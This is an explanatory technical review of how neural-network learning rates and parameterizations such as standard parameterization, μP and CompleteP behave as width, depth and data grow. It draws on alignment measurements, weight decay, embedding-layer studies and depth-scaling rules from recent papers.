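The theory predicts only the largest stable learning rate, which need not be the best one. In deep nonlinear networks, the two usually coincided once the networks were wide enough. Haas and colleagues take this as a sign that large learning rates help by preserving feature learning. The results for linear networks and random features support this interpretation, since both could still be trained at rates larger than 1/n, but those rates weren't the best. A linear network can compute only linear functions however its features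 change, and random features are fixed during training.

They also checked the predicted changes directly, in perceptrons with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate proportional to 1/√n. The hidden matrix changed the features by the same amount at every width, the effect of the input weights shrank as 1/n, and the output grew as √n. These trends were already clear at widths up to 512.

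In the preprint, Haas and colleagues tested two variations of the loss that help to isolate the mechanism. In the first, they converted the logits into probabilities and applied squared error to those. This bounds the output as cross-entropy does, but the gradient of this loss contains an extra factor that vanishes when the probabilities approach 0 or 1, so a confidently wrong network gets almost no signal to correct its error. On the artificial task, the best learning rate fell as 1/n, as it did for plain squared error. In the second, they applied LayerNorm to the logits before computing the squared error, and networks could again learn at 1/√n. Stable training at large rates therefore requires something that keeps large logits from producing large gradients without also suppressing the gradients the network needs to learn, but this need not be cross-entropy.

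How much the choice of loss affects accuracy also depends on the parameterization. In perceptrons with eight layers of weights trained by SGD on three image datasets, cross-entropy reached much higher training accuracy than squared error under SP, especially at large widths. Under μP, where both losses allow feature learning, squared error did slightly better. Cross-entropy's reputation as the better loss for classification may therefore come partly from tests under SP.

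### How wide is wide enough?

Shallow networks often did not follow the predicted pattern. On MNIST, perceptrons with three or four layers of weights worked best at a learning rate that was nearly constant across widths, although in theory their hidden layers should eventually blow up. The 1/√n rule became clear only with six or more layers. On CIFAR-10, the best rate for three-layer networks stayed the same over many widths and began to fall only at a width of 16,384.

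One reason is that such networks can recover from an early jump in their activations, for instance by switching off many of their ReLU units. Recovery becomes harder with more hidden layers, because the activations can explode in more places.

Another reason is that an asymptotic rule can take effect only at very large widths. Under a constant learning rate, the updates to the output weights should eventually outgrow the initial weights, which have size 1/√n, as the width n increases. But at a learning rate of 0.0001, the updates are so small that the initial weights still dominate at width 16,384. Haas and colleagues extrapolate both trends and estimate that the updates overtake the initial weights at a width of about 40 million. Below that width, the hidden layers would blow up more slowly than the theory predicts, and nobody could detect the later change by measuring at ordinary widths.

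Even when training is stable, the first layer of an SP network can learn less as width grows. In the artificial task, inputs had 100 coordinates but the label depended on only the first two, so the first layer had to learn which coordinates to use. Under cross-entropy, networks with one hidden layer could train at a learning rate that didn't shrink with width, and they generalized well at large widths. With two hidden layers, the best learning rate fell as 1/√n, the first layer learned less as width grew, and wider networks did worse on new data. Haas and colleagues still recommend μP's learning rates over a single global one because μP keeps the first layer learning.

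### Adam and language models

Adam changes the calculation because it moves each weight by about the learning rate, regardless of gradient size. Updates to the hidden weights therefore move the features by n × (learning rate), which is of order one when the learning rate is 1/n. SP with Adam thus learns features at the same learning rate at which SGD leaves them fixed.

The logits still grow like √n, because the output weights start at SP's size of 1/√n. Preventing this would require the learning rate to fall as n^(−3/2), which would freeze the features. For Adam, the controlled-divergence range therefore runs from α = 1 up to 3/2. Normalizing the gradient also prevents large logits from causing large steps, which explains why deep perceptrons trained with Adam had similar best learning rates under both losses.

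For GPT models trained with Adam, the best learning rate fell as about 1/√n, more slowly than this calculation suggests. The LayerNorm gains appear to be responsible. A gain multiplies a single coordinate, so it behaves like an input weight and needs a constant learning rate to keep its effect as the network widens. When Haas and colleagues fixed the gains at their initial values, the exponents of the best and the largest stable rate both moved from about −1/2 toward −1. They conclude that trainable gains stabilize training at high rates, and that the best rate is then a compromise between the rate the hidden matrices tolerate and the rate needed by the gains and the embedding layer, which is the input layer that turns each token into a vector.

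The exponent of 1/2 for SGD follows from a theorem about hidden layers. For GPT with Adam, which is much closer to how developers train language models, the exponent is an observation with a plausible explanation, based on one run per setting at three widths.

Nor had the logits of these models begun to diverge in the expected way. With Adam and a rate proportional to 1/n, the changes in the logits hardly depended on width. Haas and colleagues explain this by the size of the vocabulary. A language model has one logit per token, and the most that the initial output weights can amplify a change in the features is about

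1 + √(n/d),

where d is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With d = 50,000, this is 1.07 at width 256 and 1.29 at width 4,096, an increase of only 20%, whereas √n growth would mean a fourfold increase. The √n trend takes over only when the width is much larger than the vocabulary. GPT-3, at width 12,288, is still well below its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

SP networks trained with cross-entropy at their best learning rates do not approach the kernel limit as they get wider. The controlled-divergence limit describes the deep ones trained with SGD well. For language models trained with Adam, there is good evidence that hidden features keep changing, but the infinite-width limit describes models much wider than any that developers have built.

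### Which parameterizations developers use

Haas and colleagues describe the dominant practice as SP with a global learning rate tuned at each scale, citing OLMo 2, an open language model from 2024. One model can't establish how common the practice is, but SP remains the usual baseline. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) still presents having to retune the learning rate at each target size as SP's main drawback.

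OpenAI published the learning rates of its GPT-3 models in 2020. Haas and colleagues plotted them against width and found that the rate fell fairly regularly, as n^(−0.648). This is between the 1/√n and 1/n scalings in their own GPT experiments. By the calculation for Adam, updates to the hidden weights would change the features by an amount that grows as about n^(0.352), more than doubling with every tenfold increase in width. If OpenAI had continued this series indefinitely, only the normalization layers could have kept the activations bounded. However, batch size, depth and the number of attention heads also grew along the series, so the exponent may not reflect width alone.

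Other developers have published recipes based on μP. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, list several language models with open recipes that used variants of it, including models from the Falcon team and Cohere. For models whose training details are not public, they offer only indirect signs:

| Model | Sign that Kosson and colleagues report |
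|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta used an internal technique called MetaP |
| Grok-2 | Its configuration files suggest μP |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI's report cites a central μP paper with OpenAI co-authors |

These signs differ in strength. A configuration file can record the settings a developer used, while a citation shows only that the developer knew of the method. We can't tell from the name MetaP how its settings change with width. The survey dates from October 2025, so it doesn't cover models released in 2026.

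Research on μP has continued since then, partly at organizations that train large models. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes learning-rate transfer with μP as widespread for dense models, which use all their weights on every token, but experimental for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives scaling rules for grouped-query attention, which saves memory by having several attention heads share the same keys and values. The team included researchers at the chip company Cerebras and at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. Such work shows interest in μP, but not that any particular model was trained with it.

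Developers can also have good reasons to keep the default settings. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) compares default settings with a version of μP on models of about 10 million to 500 million parameters that predict what users will do next. Across four sizes, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 5 with the default settings and about 2 with μP. But the models with default settings had lower loss at every size. A developer able to tune each model separately would have chosen the default settings here, because μP would have saved tuning but produced a worse model.

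Even when a model is said to use μP, that may not settle which limit its family approaches. Kosson and colleagues, for example, use "μP" as shorthand for a simpler recipe that keeps SP's initial output weights and takes only the per-layer learning rates from μP. By the analysis of Haas and colleagues, the logits in this recipe still diverge once the width far exceeds the number of outputs, whereas in full μP they stay bounded, so the recipe's limit belongs to the controlled-divergence regime.

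## Does the maximal update scaling work for the reasons its theory gives?

Developers use μP mostly for learning-rate transfer, meaning that the best learning rate for a narrow network stays close to the best one for a much wider network. This lets them tune the rate on the narrow network, which takes less compute. In the theory, transfer follows from feature learning: if a given base learning rate changes each layer's features by the same amount at any width, a rate that suits one width should suit them all. Transfer would then be evidence that large networks behave as the theory describes. But the derivation of μP assumes that weight updates line up with the activations they multiply, and measurements in trained language models have put that assumption in doubt.

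### Tuning a small network to train a large one

*Tensor Programs V* extends its central-limit example to explain transfer. In the coin-toss version, we want the scaled total to fall between 1 and 2 as often as possible. The best scaling factor c falls from about 0.147 at 100 tosses to 0.0147 at 10,000. If we write c = α/√n, where n is the number of tosses, the best α is about 1.47 in both cases, so we could find it with 100 tosses and reuse it for 10,000. μP is meant to do the same for the learning rate and several other settings.

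The first large demonstration, in 2022, used GPT-3. The team tuned a version of width 256 with about 40 million parameters, then copied the settings to a version of width 4,096 with 6.7 billion. Tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model once. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a model trained with OpenAI's original settings, and performed about as well as OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter model. The comparison was flawed because the baseline used a different attention mechanism by mistake and had lower numerical precision. Smaller experiments gave clearer evidence that the parameterization mattered. When the team copied settings from a quarter-width translation model, training diverged under SP, while under μP the copied settings worked as well as tuning the full model directly.

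### A proof for linear networks

Soufiane Hayou's *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* gave the first proof of learning rate transfer for deep networks. Let ηₙ be the learning rate that gives the lowest training loss after a fixed number of steps at width n. Hayou says that transfer occurs if ηₙ converges to a positive number as n grows.

The proof covers networks without nonlinearities, trained by gradient descent on the whole dataset with squared-error loss. For simplicity, only the L hidden matrices train. The output after one step is then a polynomial in the learning rate,

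f = f₀ + φ₁η + φ₂η² + … + φ_Lηᴸ.

Under μP, f₀ and every coefficient from φ₂ onward vanish as the width grows. The output therefore becomes proportional to η, and the loss becomes a parabola in η whose minimum we can calculate directly. For a single training example with target y, whose input coordinates have mean square s, the output approaches ηLsy. The best rate therefore approaches 1/(Ls), which is 1/3 for a network with three hidden matrices and s = 1. Hayou proves that, for one training step, the gap between ηₙ and its limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

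After two or more steps, high powers of η no longer vanish, and there is no simple formula for the minimum. Hayou uses the Master Theorem to show that the coefficients still converge. The limiting loss slopes downward at η = 0 and goes to infinity as η grows, so it reaches its minimum at a positive, finite η. If only one η minimizes the limiting loss, the best learning rates of finite networks converge to it.

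Under the standard parameterization (SP) with a constant learning rate, the initial output weights are √n times larger than under the maximal update parameterization, where n is the width, and the same learning rate moves the output n times as far. Hayou proves that the best learning rate, measured after one training step, goes to zero under SP as the width grows. In experiments it fell roughly as 1/n.

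We can fix this failure by writing the SP learning rate as η/n. The extra factor of n then cancels, and the best η for a single example again approaches 1/(Ls). But SP with a rate of η/n leads to the kernel limit, where training doesn't change the features. The calculation also applies to NTP, although Hayou suggests, without a detailed proof, that the best rate there grows without bound. Haas and colleagues observed something similar in real training: with squared-error loss, the best rate for deep perceptrons under SP fell as 1/n, so η roughly transferred. In Hayou's model, at least, transfer requires only that the output change by a finite, nonzero amount in the limit. The features need not change, although *Tensor Programs V* had argued that a kernel limit rules out transfer.

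### Two growth rates

Hayou's proof holds for a fixed number of training steps as width goes to infinity. Whether the same reasoning applies to a long training run depends on alignment, which is how closely a weight matrix or its update lines up with the activations it acts on.

When a training step changes a weight matrix by ΔW, each preactivation changes by a sum of n products, each an entry of ΔW times an incoming activation. This sum grows like n if the products have a nonzero mean, by the law of large numbers, but only like √n if they are independent with mean zero, by the central limit theorem.

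Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate η, so at width n the preactivations change by about ηn with full alignment and η√n with none. To keep this change the same at every width, η must fall as 1/n in the first case and 1/√n in the second.

Yang and Hu's theory implies full alignment between updates and activations. With one training example, gradient descent makes each row of the weight update ΔW a multiple of the layer's input x, so the update aligns perfectly with that example. The theory also implies that changes in the last layer's features align with the initial output weights, which is why μP makes those weights smaller than SP does. Both properties follow from the theory when the width goes to infinity and the number of steps and the batch size stay fixed, but they are assumptions for a language model trained for tens of thousands of steps on large batches.

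### Three measurements of alignment

Everett, Xiao and colleagues questioned both assumptions in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024). They trained transformers with up to 26.8 billion parameters for 50,000 steps, and compared the size of Wx with the sizes of the weight matrix W and the activations x. They expressed the result as a power of the width, where an exponent of 0.5 means no alignment and 1 means full alignment. With Adam, the exponent started at 0.5 and never exceeded 0.8 in the MLP layers. In the output layer it rose above 0.9 early in training under μP, but was much lower for most of the run. They concluded that the theory might be too cautious, and that larger learning rates might be safe.

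Haas and colleagues objected that this measure mixes the initial weights with the updates. For example, in a layer of width 4,096 whose initial weights have size 1/64, a perfectly aligned update with entries of size 1/4,096 changes the preactivations by as much as their original size. Yet the exponent rises only from 0.5 to about 0.54, because the random initial weights account for almost all of the size of W.

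They therefore measured the total update since initialization separately from the initial weights, and measured matrix size with the operator norm instead of the Frobenius norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, while the operator norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. A matrix that has accumulated many unrelated updates can have a large Frobenius norm even though only a few of them affect its output for a given input. In transformers trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, alignment in the operator norm declined during training but hardly depended on width, even after about 2,000 batches.

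Kosson and colleagues then reached the opposite conclusion for LLaMA-style language models, also trained with AdamW. They measured the alignment of single updates in the Frobenius norm. It matched the theory only briefly at the start of training, then came to depend on width. In their main experiment, they trained a model of width 2,048 on 20 billion tokens, or about 19,000 batches.

### How much do norms and batch sizes explain?

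Kosson and colleagues trace the breakdown to batch size. An update averages the gradients of B examples. Its effect on one of them has two parts: a contribution from the example itself, which is fully aligned, and interference from all the others. If the examples are unrelated, each interfering term is weaker by a factor of about √n, but there are B − 1 of them with random signs. The ratio of interference to self-contribution is therefore about

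√B/√n = √(B/n).

Every token in a language model acts as an example, so a batch of about a million tokens at a width of 2,048 gives a ratio of about 23. The ratio is zero in the infinite-width limit, because B stays fixed as the width grows. Real gradients are strongly correlated across examples at first, which keeps the update aligned. As the correlation fades, the interference dominates.

The choice of norm explains much of the remaining disagreement. A square matrix of independent random numbers has no special alignment with its input. In the Frobenius norm, its alignment is about 1/√n, which falls with width. In the operator norm, it is about 1/2 at every width, because a random matrix stretches a typical vector about half as much as the vector it stretches most. Steady alignment in the operator norm therefore can't rule out the √n growth rate. The growth rate also depends on how the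 operator norm of the update grows with width. If Adam changes every entry by η, this norm is about ηn when all the rows point the same way, but only about 2η√n when the entries have random signs.

So the results of Haas and colleagues and of Kosson and colleagues are compatible. Haas and colleagues also measured the feature changes directly, which gives the theory stronger support. They found that the accumulated updates in Adam-trained transformers changed the features about as the theory predicts. Single updates late in training could still be poorly aligned. Successive updates partly share a direction, and the shared part builds up faster than the interference, so the total might stay aligned even when individual updates are not.

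The learning rates that worked best are further evidence. Everett and colleagues derived separate rates for each type of layer, assuming either full alignment or no alignment, and tested them with Adam. With the full-alignment rates, the best base rate was almost constant across widths under SP, NTP and μP, with exponents between −0.02 and −0.06. With the no-alignment rates, it fell as the width n grew, with exponents between −0.58 and −0.69, which is roughly the factor of √n that these rates had left out. The full-alignment rates therefore matched the scaling of the optimum much more closely, although the no-alignment rates gave slightly lower loss under NTP and μP.

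The experiments gave less support to the second assumption, about the initial output weights. If it held at practical widths, SP would need small learning rates to keep its logits from growing too large, and would lose feature learning. But SP with full-alignment learning rates for each layer reached a loss of 2.572 at 26.8 billion parameters, against 2.599 for μP tuned equally carefully. An SP model with 15.3 billion parameters even beat the largest μP model. Everett and colleagues point out that *Tensor Programs V* had compared μP with an SP baseline that used a single learning rate for all layers.

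Haas and colleagues attribute this success to cross-entropy loss, which tolerates diverging logits. They also found that on image datasets and an artificial task, the SP recipe's best learning rate fell with width and so didn't transfer. The recipe may have looked better on text because a language model's large vocabulary delays the divergence.

### Weight decay takes over

If the updates lose their alignment, μP's 1/n learning rate for hidden weights should be too small for most of training. Kosson and colleagues argue that weight decay compensates for this.

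AdamW shrinks every weight by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient, and adds an update of size about η. If successive updates point in unrelated directions, each adds about η² to the mean square of the weights, while the shrinking removes 2ηλ times that mean square. These balance when the weights have size √(η/(2λ)). An update is then a fraction √(2ηλ) of the current weights, so late in training the relative size of updates depends only on the product ηλ.

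For a network m times as wide, μP divides the learning rate η by m. Practitioners commonly either leave the weight decay coefficient λ unchanged, which is the standard method, or multiply it by m to keep ηλ constant, which is the independent method. Several groups had found that learning rates transfer well only with independent weight decay. This is puzzling because the independent method cancels μP's scaling late in training.

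Kosson and colleagues explain this through relative changes. The relative change in a layer's output equals the relative change in its weights times the alignment ratio, which is the alignment of the update divided by the alignment of the weights. According to μP, this ratio grows like √n. In the LLaMA models it did so at the start of training, but soon fell to about 1 at every width. The table shows the consequences for a network 16 times as wide as the one used for tuning, with each quantity relative to its value in the narrower network.

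| Wide network relative to narrow | Start of training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment ratio | 4 | 1 |
| Relative weight update, standard decay | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Relative weight update, independent decay | 1/4 | 1 |
| Relative feature change, standard decay | 1 | 1/4 |
| Relative feature change, independent decay | 1 | 1 |

Only independent weight decay keeps the relative feature change the same at both widths throughout training. On this account, μP's learning rates act as an extra warmup (a period of smaller steps at the start), and weight decay then controls how fast the features change.

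This predicts that a suitable warmup could replace μP's scaling. Kosson and colleagues trained models without the scaling, using several warmup schedules. Extending the usual linear warmup to half of training did not give transfer as good as the scaling does. Adding a factor that starts at 1/m and rises exponentially worked much better, although training was still somewhat less stable at high learning rates. ResNet image classifiers didn't need the extra warmup.

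This account supports the idea behind μP, that learning rates transfer when features change at the same relative speed at every width. But μP's formula for achieving this is right only early in training.

### The embedding layer

*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) writes SP and μP for transformers trained with AdamW so that the two differ in only four places. In SP, all layers share one tuned learning rate, which the paper writes as a base rate divided by n.

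| Setting | SP | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | 1/n | Constant |
| LayerNorm learning rate | 1/n | Constant |
| Variance of initial output weights | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Attention scores divided by (d = size of a head) | √d | d |

Switching each setting separately gives 16 combinations. Kalra and Barkeshli trained all of them for 10,000 steps at widths from 128 to 2,048. They judged transfer by how well a simple formula fitted the loss at different widths and learning rates, whether errors in the learning rate raised the loss more or less as width grew, and how much each combination would worsen the loss at very large width.

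SP did nearly as well as μP on the last two tests, but its training was unstable near the best learning rate, which made its loss curves noisy and its fitting error about three times as large. Giving the embedding layer a constant learning rate removed the instability and made SP match μP on all three measures. Lowering the embedding layer's learning rate in μP caused the same instability. Changing the initial output weights had little effect, which fits the result of Everett and colleagues. Raising the learning rate of the LayerNorm parameters in SP made the instability worse. Changing only the attention scaling, in either SP or μP, made errors in the learning rate more harmful as width grew.

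The embedding layer only looks up vectors, so its output involves no sum over n terms. A learning rate scaled as 1/n only makes the layer learn 16 times more slowly at width 2,048 than at width 128. Kalra and Barkeshli also changed this layer's learning rate partway through training. Lowering it early in a μP run left a loss gap of 0.1 to 0.2 at the end, and raising it early in an SP run removed the instability. They don't know why a layer that learns too slowly would destabilize the others.

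*Tensor Programs V* had already said that word embeddings barely learn in wide SP models, so the ablations support part of the original explanation. They also show that μP's main advantage over SP has little to do with the disputed alignment assumption, because an embedding lookup involves no sum over n terms that could align. But the ablations can't show that alignment is irrelevant, since the learning rate for the hidden matrices scaled as 1/n in all 16 combinations.

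Kalra and Barkeshli also found that weight decay plays a limited role. Stable combinations transferred well without it, and no amount of it made the unstable ones equally predictable. They used one random seed per setting, models of up to about 1 billion parameters, and shorter training than in the main experiment of Kosson and colleagues, who themselves found that learning rates transfer partly without weight decay.

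### Fitting the learning rate instead

Developers can also measure how the best learning rate changes and extrapolate the trend. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, published in January 2026, compared this approach with μP. Yunhua Zhou and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory trained mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters, using one learning rate for all layers. They fitted the best rate with

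η = 38.46 N^(−0.22) D^(−0.35),

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. According to this formula, doubling the model lowers the best rate by about 14%. For the μP approach, they tuned the learning rate and initialization on a model with 2 billion parameters and transferred them.

The fitted rate did better than μP on models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. After a final phase of training on high-quality data, the smaller model scored 43.5% with the fitted rate and 42.2% with μP on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

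Zhou and colleagues then looked for separate learning rates for the embedding, hidden, router and output layers, and found almost no improvement over a single rate. This seems to conflict with Kalra and Barkeshli. One reason may be that Zhou and colleagues' models use QK-Norm, which rescales the vectors that attention compares. The models' attention scores did not grow with width under the standard settings, but did without QK-Norm in the calculation. The initialization also differed, since nearly all weights started with a standard deviation of 0.02 at every width, whereas SP shrinks the hidden weights as width grows.

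The result is a reason not to rely on μP to find the best settings for a large run. It is weaker evidence against the theory of width, because the transfer rules also had to cover mixture-of-experts layers, weight decay, a longer training run and, for the larger model, a change in depth. The error could have come from any of these.

### Transfer without convergence

Transferring the best learning rate from a narrow network to a wide one is useful only because that rate stabilizes at widths where the loss is still falling. If the narrow network already computed nearly the same function, nobody would need to train the wide one. *Tensor Programs V* called this early stabilization of the learning rate a theoretical puzzle. In one of its experiments, a four-layer GPT-3 model with fixed settings kept improving as its width increased from 256 to 32,768, so the narrow versions were not close to the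 limit in performance.

The formula that Kalra and Barkeshli fitted to their results helps explain how this can happen. Let ν be the logarithm of the learning rate. In a simplified version with constant curvature H, the loss at width n is

L = L∞ + An^(−α) + ½H(ν − ν∞ − Bn^(−β))²,

where L∞ and ν∞ are the limits of the lowest loss and the best ν. A network that uses the limiting rate ν∞ pays a penalty of ½HB²n^(−2β), because the loss is flat near its minimum. With A, B and H equal to 1 and both exponents equal to 1/2, a network of width 256 has a loss 0.0625 above the limit, but using the limiting rate costs it only about 0.002. The learning rate can therefore look settled long before the network does.

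These exponents are only an illustration, and real ones may not be as favorable. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, distinguish weak transfer, which they expect to hold quite generally as width grows, from transfer fast enough to save much computation. They give artificial examples in which weak transfer occurs without fast transfer. They conjecture that transfer is fast when a few directions in the training dynamics determine the best learning rate, and they found signs of this in networks trained with SGD and Adam.

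Successful transfer is therefore weak evidence that a network is near the μP limit. It shows that the best learning rate barely changes over the widths tested, but the network's outputs and internal features may still be far from their limits. Transfer also doesn't identify which limit a family of networks approaches. Learning rates have transferred approximately for perceptrons from a family that approaches the kernel limit, and for SP language models whose logits should eventually diverge. Testing whether a network is close to the μP limit requires comparing its outputs and features with those of wider networks, as Vyas and colleagues did.

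## What changes when depth, data and training time grow with width?

The width limits described so far hold the number of layers, the dataset and the number of training steps fixed while the width n goes to infinity. Developers who build a larger model usually also add layers and train on more data for longer. The limit can then depend on how fast these quantities grow relative to width, as well as on the parameterization.

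As Simon and colleagues explain, some limits commute, which means that sending either quantity to infinity first gives the same result. In other cases the result depends on the ratio between the two quantities. For a random matrix with P rows, n columns and entries of variance 1/P, where n is smaller than P, the singular values lie between about 1 − √(n/P) and 1 + √(n/P). These values describe how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. However large both numbers become, the range is about 0.9 to 1.1 if P is 100n and 0.5 to 1.5 if P is 4n, so the limit of a large matrix is defined only once n/P is specified.

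### Depth relative to width

Under NTP, a finite plain network, such as a multilayer perceptron, departs from its infinite-width limit by an amount that depends on the ratio of depth to width. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin calculate this departure in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021). Each layer of width n adds about 1/n, so the total over L layers depends on L/n.

If the ratio of depth to width, L/n, goes to zero, the features don't change during training. The book calls such networks "not really deep", even if they have many layers. At a small but nonzero ratio, the features do change, and the leading correction to the kernel limit describes the trained network accurately. At large ratios, networks that start from different random weights behave so differently that they become hard to train. The best ratio lies in between, and it is higher for networks with residual connections,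 which add a layer's input to its output.

Networks in NTP may therefore avoid the kernel limit if depth grows with width. A network with 10 layers of 1,000 units has a depth-to-width ratio of 0.01. Widening the layers to 10,000 units lowers the ratio to 0.001, but also increasing the depth to 100 layers keeps it at 0.01. Yang and Hu's theorem doesn't exclude feature learning when depth and width grow together, because it assumes fixed depth.

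Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, extended the argument to the parameterizations between NTP and μP. Yaida imposed two requirements: the hidden preactivations start at order one, and every layer contributes equally to the NTK. These settle everything except the initial size of the output weights, which can be n^(−(1+s)/2) for any s from 0 to 1. NTP has s = 0 and μP has s = 1. The leading effect of feature learning is then proportional to

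γ = L / n^(1−s).

At fixed depth, γ vanishes for every s below 1, in agreement with the Dynamical Dichotomy. But if depth grows as n^(1−s), γ stays constant and the features keep changing. Under NTP, this requires depth proportional to width. For s = 1/2, a network 100 times as wide needs 10 times as many layers. Under μP, it needs no extra layers.

NTP leads to the kernel limit only along some scaling paths, but it still differs from μP along the others. When γ is small, theorists can solve the training equations approximately by treating feature learning as a correction. Under μP, γ equals the depth, so it is never small and this method fails. If an NTP network's depth grows in proportion to its width, the variation between random starts also doesn't average out, because it depends on the depth-to-width ratio L/n.

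The depth-to-width ratio is hard to apply directly to current language models. GPT-3 has 96 layers at width 12,288, a ratio of about 0.008, which would be small for a plain network. But GPT-3 is a transformer with residual connections, and Yaida's calculation covers multilayer perceptrons with smooth activation functions.

### How much each residual block should contribute

In a residual network, each block adds its output to a running vector x instead of replacing it:

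x → x + m F(x).

In a transformer, F is either an attention block or a small perceptron. The multiplier m has to shrink as the number of blocks L increases to keep x from growing, and the two main candidates are 1/√L and 1/L.

The calculation is the same as for the output multiplier of a shallow network, with depth in place of width. At initialization, the outputs of the L blocks have random signs, so with a multiplier m on each block they add up to about m√L, and m = 1/√L keeps the sum at order one. The changes that training makes to the blocks tend to line up. If each block's output changes by δ, the running vector changes by about Lmδ, so a change of order one requires δ to be about 1/(Lm). This is 1/√L when m = 1/√L and 1 when m = 1/L. With 100 blocks, each block's output changes by about 0.1 in the first case and about 1 in the second.

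If the width follows μP, the running vector changes by order one under both rules, so neither puts the network as a whole in the kernel regime. Under the 1/√L rule, however, the individual blocks are lazy. According to Simon and colleagues, in the infinite-depth limit the running vector changes smoothly from block to block under 1/L, but moves partly at random under 1/√L, like a diffusing particle.

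Greg Yang and colleagues argued in 2023 that 1/√L works best in practice and that no multiplier allows true transfer of settings across depth. In *Don't be lazy* (2025), Dey, Zhang and colleagues tested this on transformers with 2 to 128 layers, each trained on 300 million tokens. The best learning rate and the best initial weight size both shifted with depth under SP, μP without a depth correction, and the 1/√L rule, but neither shifted under the 1/L rule. The 1/L rule was also the only one under which deeper models consistently reached a lower loss with the settings tuned at two layers.

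Dey and colleagues call the 1/L rule CompleteP because every layer's representation remains nonlinear in the weights of that layer and all earlier ones. CompleteP also adjusts some of the optimizer's settings for depth.

The theory behind these rules assumes a fixed number of tokens, so Dey and colleagues repeated the test with 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the best use of a computing budget. Learning rate mattered much less here, but CompleteP still gave the lowest losses without retuning. At 1.9 billion parameters, it needed 11.8% less computation than μP for models of the best shape, and 34.4% less for models with 179 layers.

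In 2020, an OpenAI team found that transformers did best when their width was about 100 times their depth, and many developers have kept that ratio since. The team used SP, under which deep models suffer from poorly tuned hyperparameters. With CompleteP, even models with a ratio of about 10 were nearly compute-optimal. The apparent disadvantage of deep, narrow transformers was therefore partly an effect of the parameterization.

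### Why the structure of the block matters

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, explain why transformers need the smaller multiplier. Suppose each block multiplies its input by two matrices, W₁ and then W₂. A training step changes the block's contribution by

m (ΔW₂W₁ + W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁) x.

Let w be the typical factor by which each matrix scales its input, and δ the corresponding factor for each update. Zheng and colleagues require each of the three terms to have an effect of order one when summed over the L blocks, so mwδ and mδ² must both be about 1/L. This makes δ about as large as w. Since w is of order one under μP, m must be about 1/L.

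With m = 1/√L, the first two terms require δ = 1/√L. The last term then adds up to L × 1/√L × 1/L = 1/√L over the whole network, which is 0.1 with 100 blocks and vanishes as depth grows. The part of the output change that came from both layers moving together vanished in the same way in the shallow network under NTP. A block with a single matrix has no such term, so any multiplier up to 1/√L is acceptable. Attention and perceptron blocks contain several matrices, so the stricter rule applies to them.

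Zheng and colleagues derived the condition for a linear residual network and a single training step. Extending it to real training requires further assumptions, including the disputed assumption that updates align with the features they act on. Their experiments with GPT-2-style models support the result. The CompleteP-style rule produced stable feature learning and let settings transfer across width and depth, while SP and the 1/√L rule often did not.

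The multiplier alone doesn't determine the limit. For blocks with one matrix, another published rule also uses 1/L but scales the learning rate differently. Simon and colleagues, who knew of the CompleteP results, still consider it unclear which infinite-depth limit is more important to study. For transformers, the evidence on loss and transfer favors 1/L, but transfer alone doesn't show that a network is near its limit.

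### Data that grows with the network

A wide enough network can fit any fixed set of training examples exactly. Simon and colleagues point out that a limit with infinitely many parameters and fixed data therefore can't reproduce scaling laws. They expect a theory of these laws will have to let data and parameters grow together.

Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, call a network "super-wide" if its width goes to infinity while the input dimension, batch size and number of steps stay fixed. They note that this limit describes convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 well, but overestimates performance when the total amount of data is large compared with the model. It also can't show how training differs between widths, because those differences disappear in the limit.

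Lauditi and colleagues therefore studied deep linear networks in which width n, input dimension D and number of training examples P all go to infinity, with fixed ratios

α = P/D and ν = n/D.

The inputs are random, and the target is a linear function of the input plus noise. If each step uses a fresh batch instead of the whole dataset, the batch size replaces P. Because ν stays finite, the theory can be used to compare a network half as wide as its input with one four times as wide as its input.

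At initialization, the singular values of the hidden weight matrices fill a continuous range, as for any large random matrix. Training adds a structured change in a few directions, and once this change is strong enough, a few singular values separate from the rest. Under μP, the theory predicts that they separate after almost the same number of steps at every ν and then grow at almost the same rate. Under NTP, their growth depends strongly on ν and approaches a lazy limit as ν increases.

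The sharpness of the loss limits how large the learning rate can be, and in this model the sharpness follows the largest eigenvalue of the NTK. Under μP, that eigenvalue grows in nearly the same way at all widths, so the largest stable learning rate hardly changes with width, even though the networks reach different losses. The model thus reproduces a puzzling feature of learning-rate transfer in practice, which is that the best learning rate stops changing much as width grows, long before the loss does.

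Real networks match this picture only on simple tasks. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a few singular values separated from the rest, which stayed in place, and networks of width 256 behaved much like those of width 2,048. In a classifier trained on ImageNet, and even more clearly in GPT-style models trained on 4 billion tokens, training changed the singular values across their entire range.

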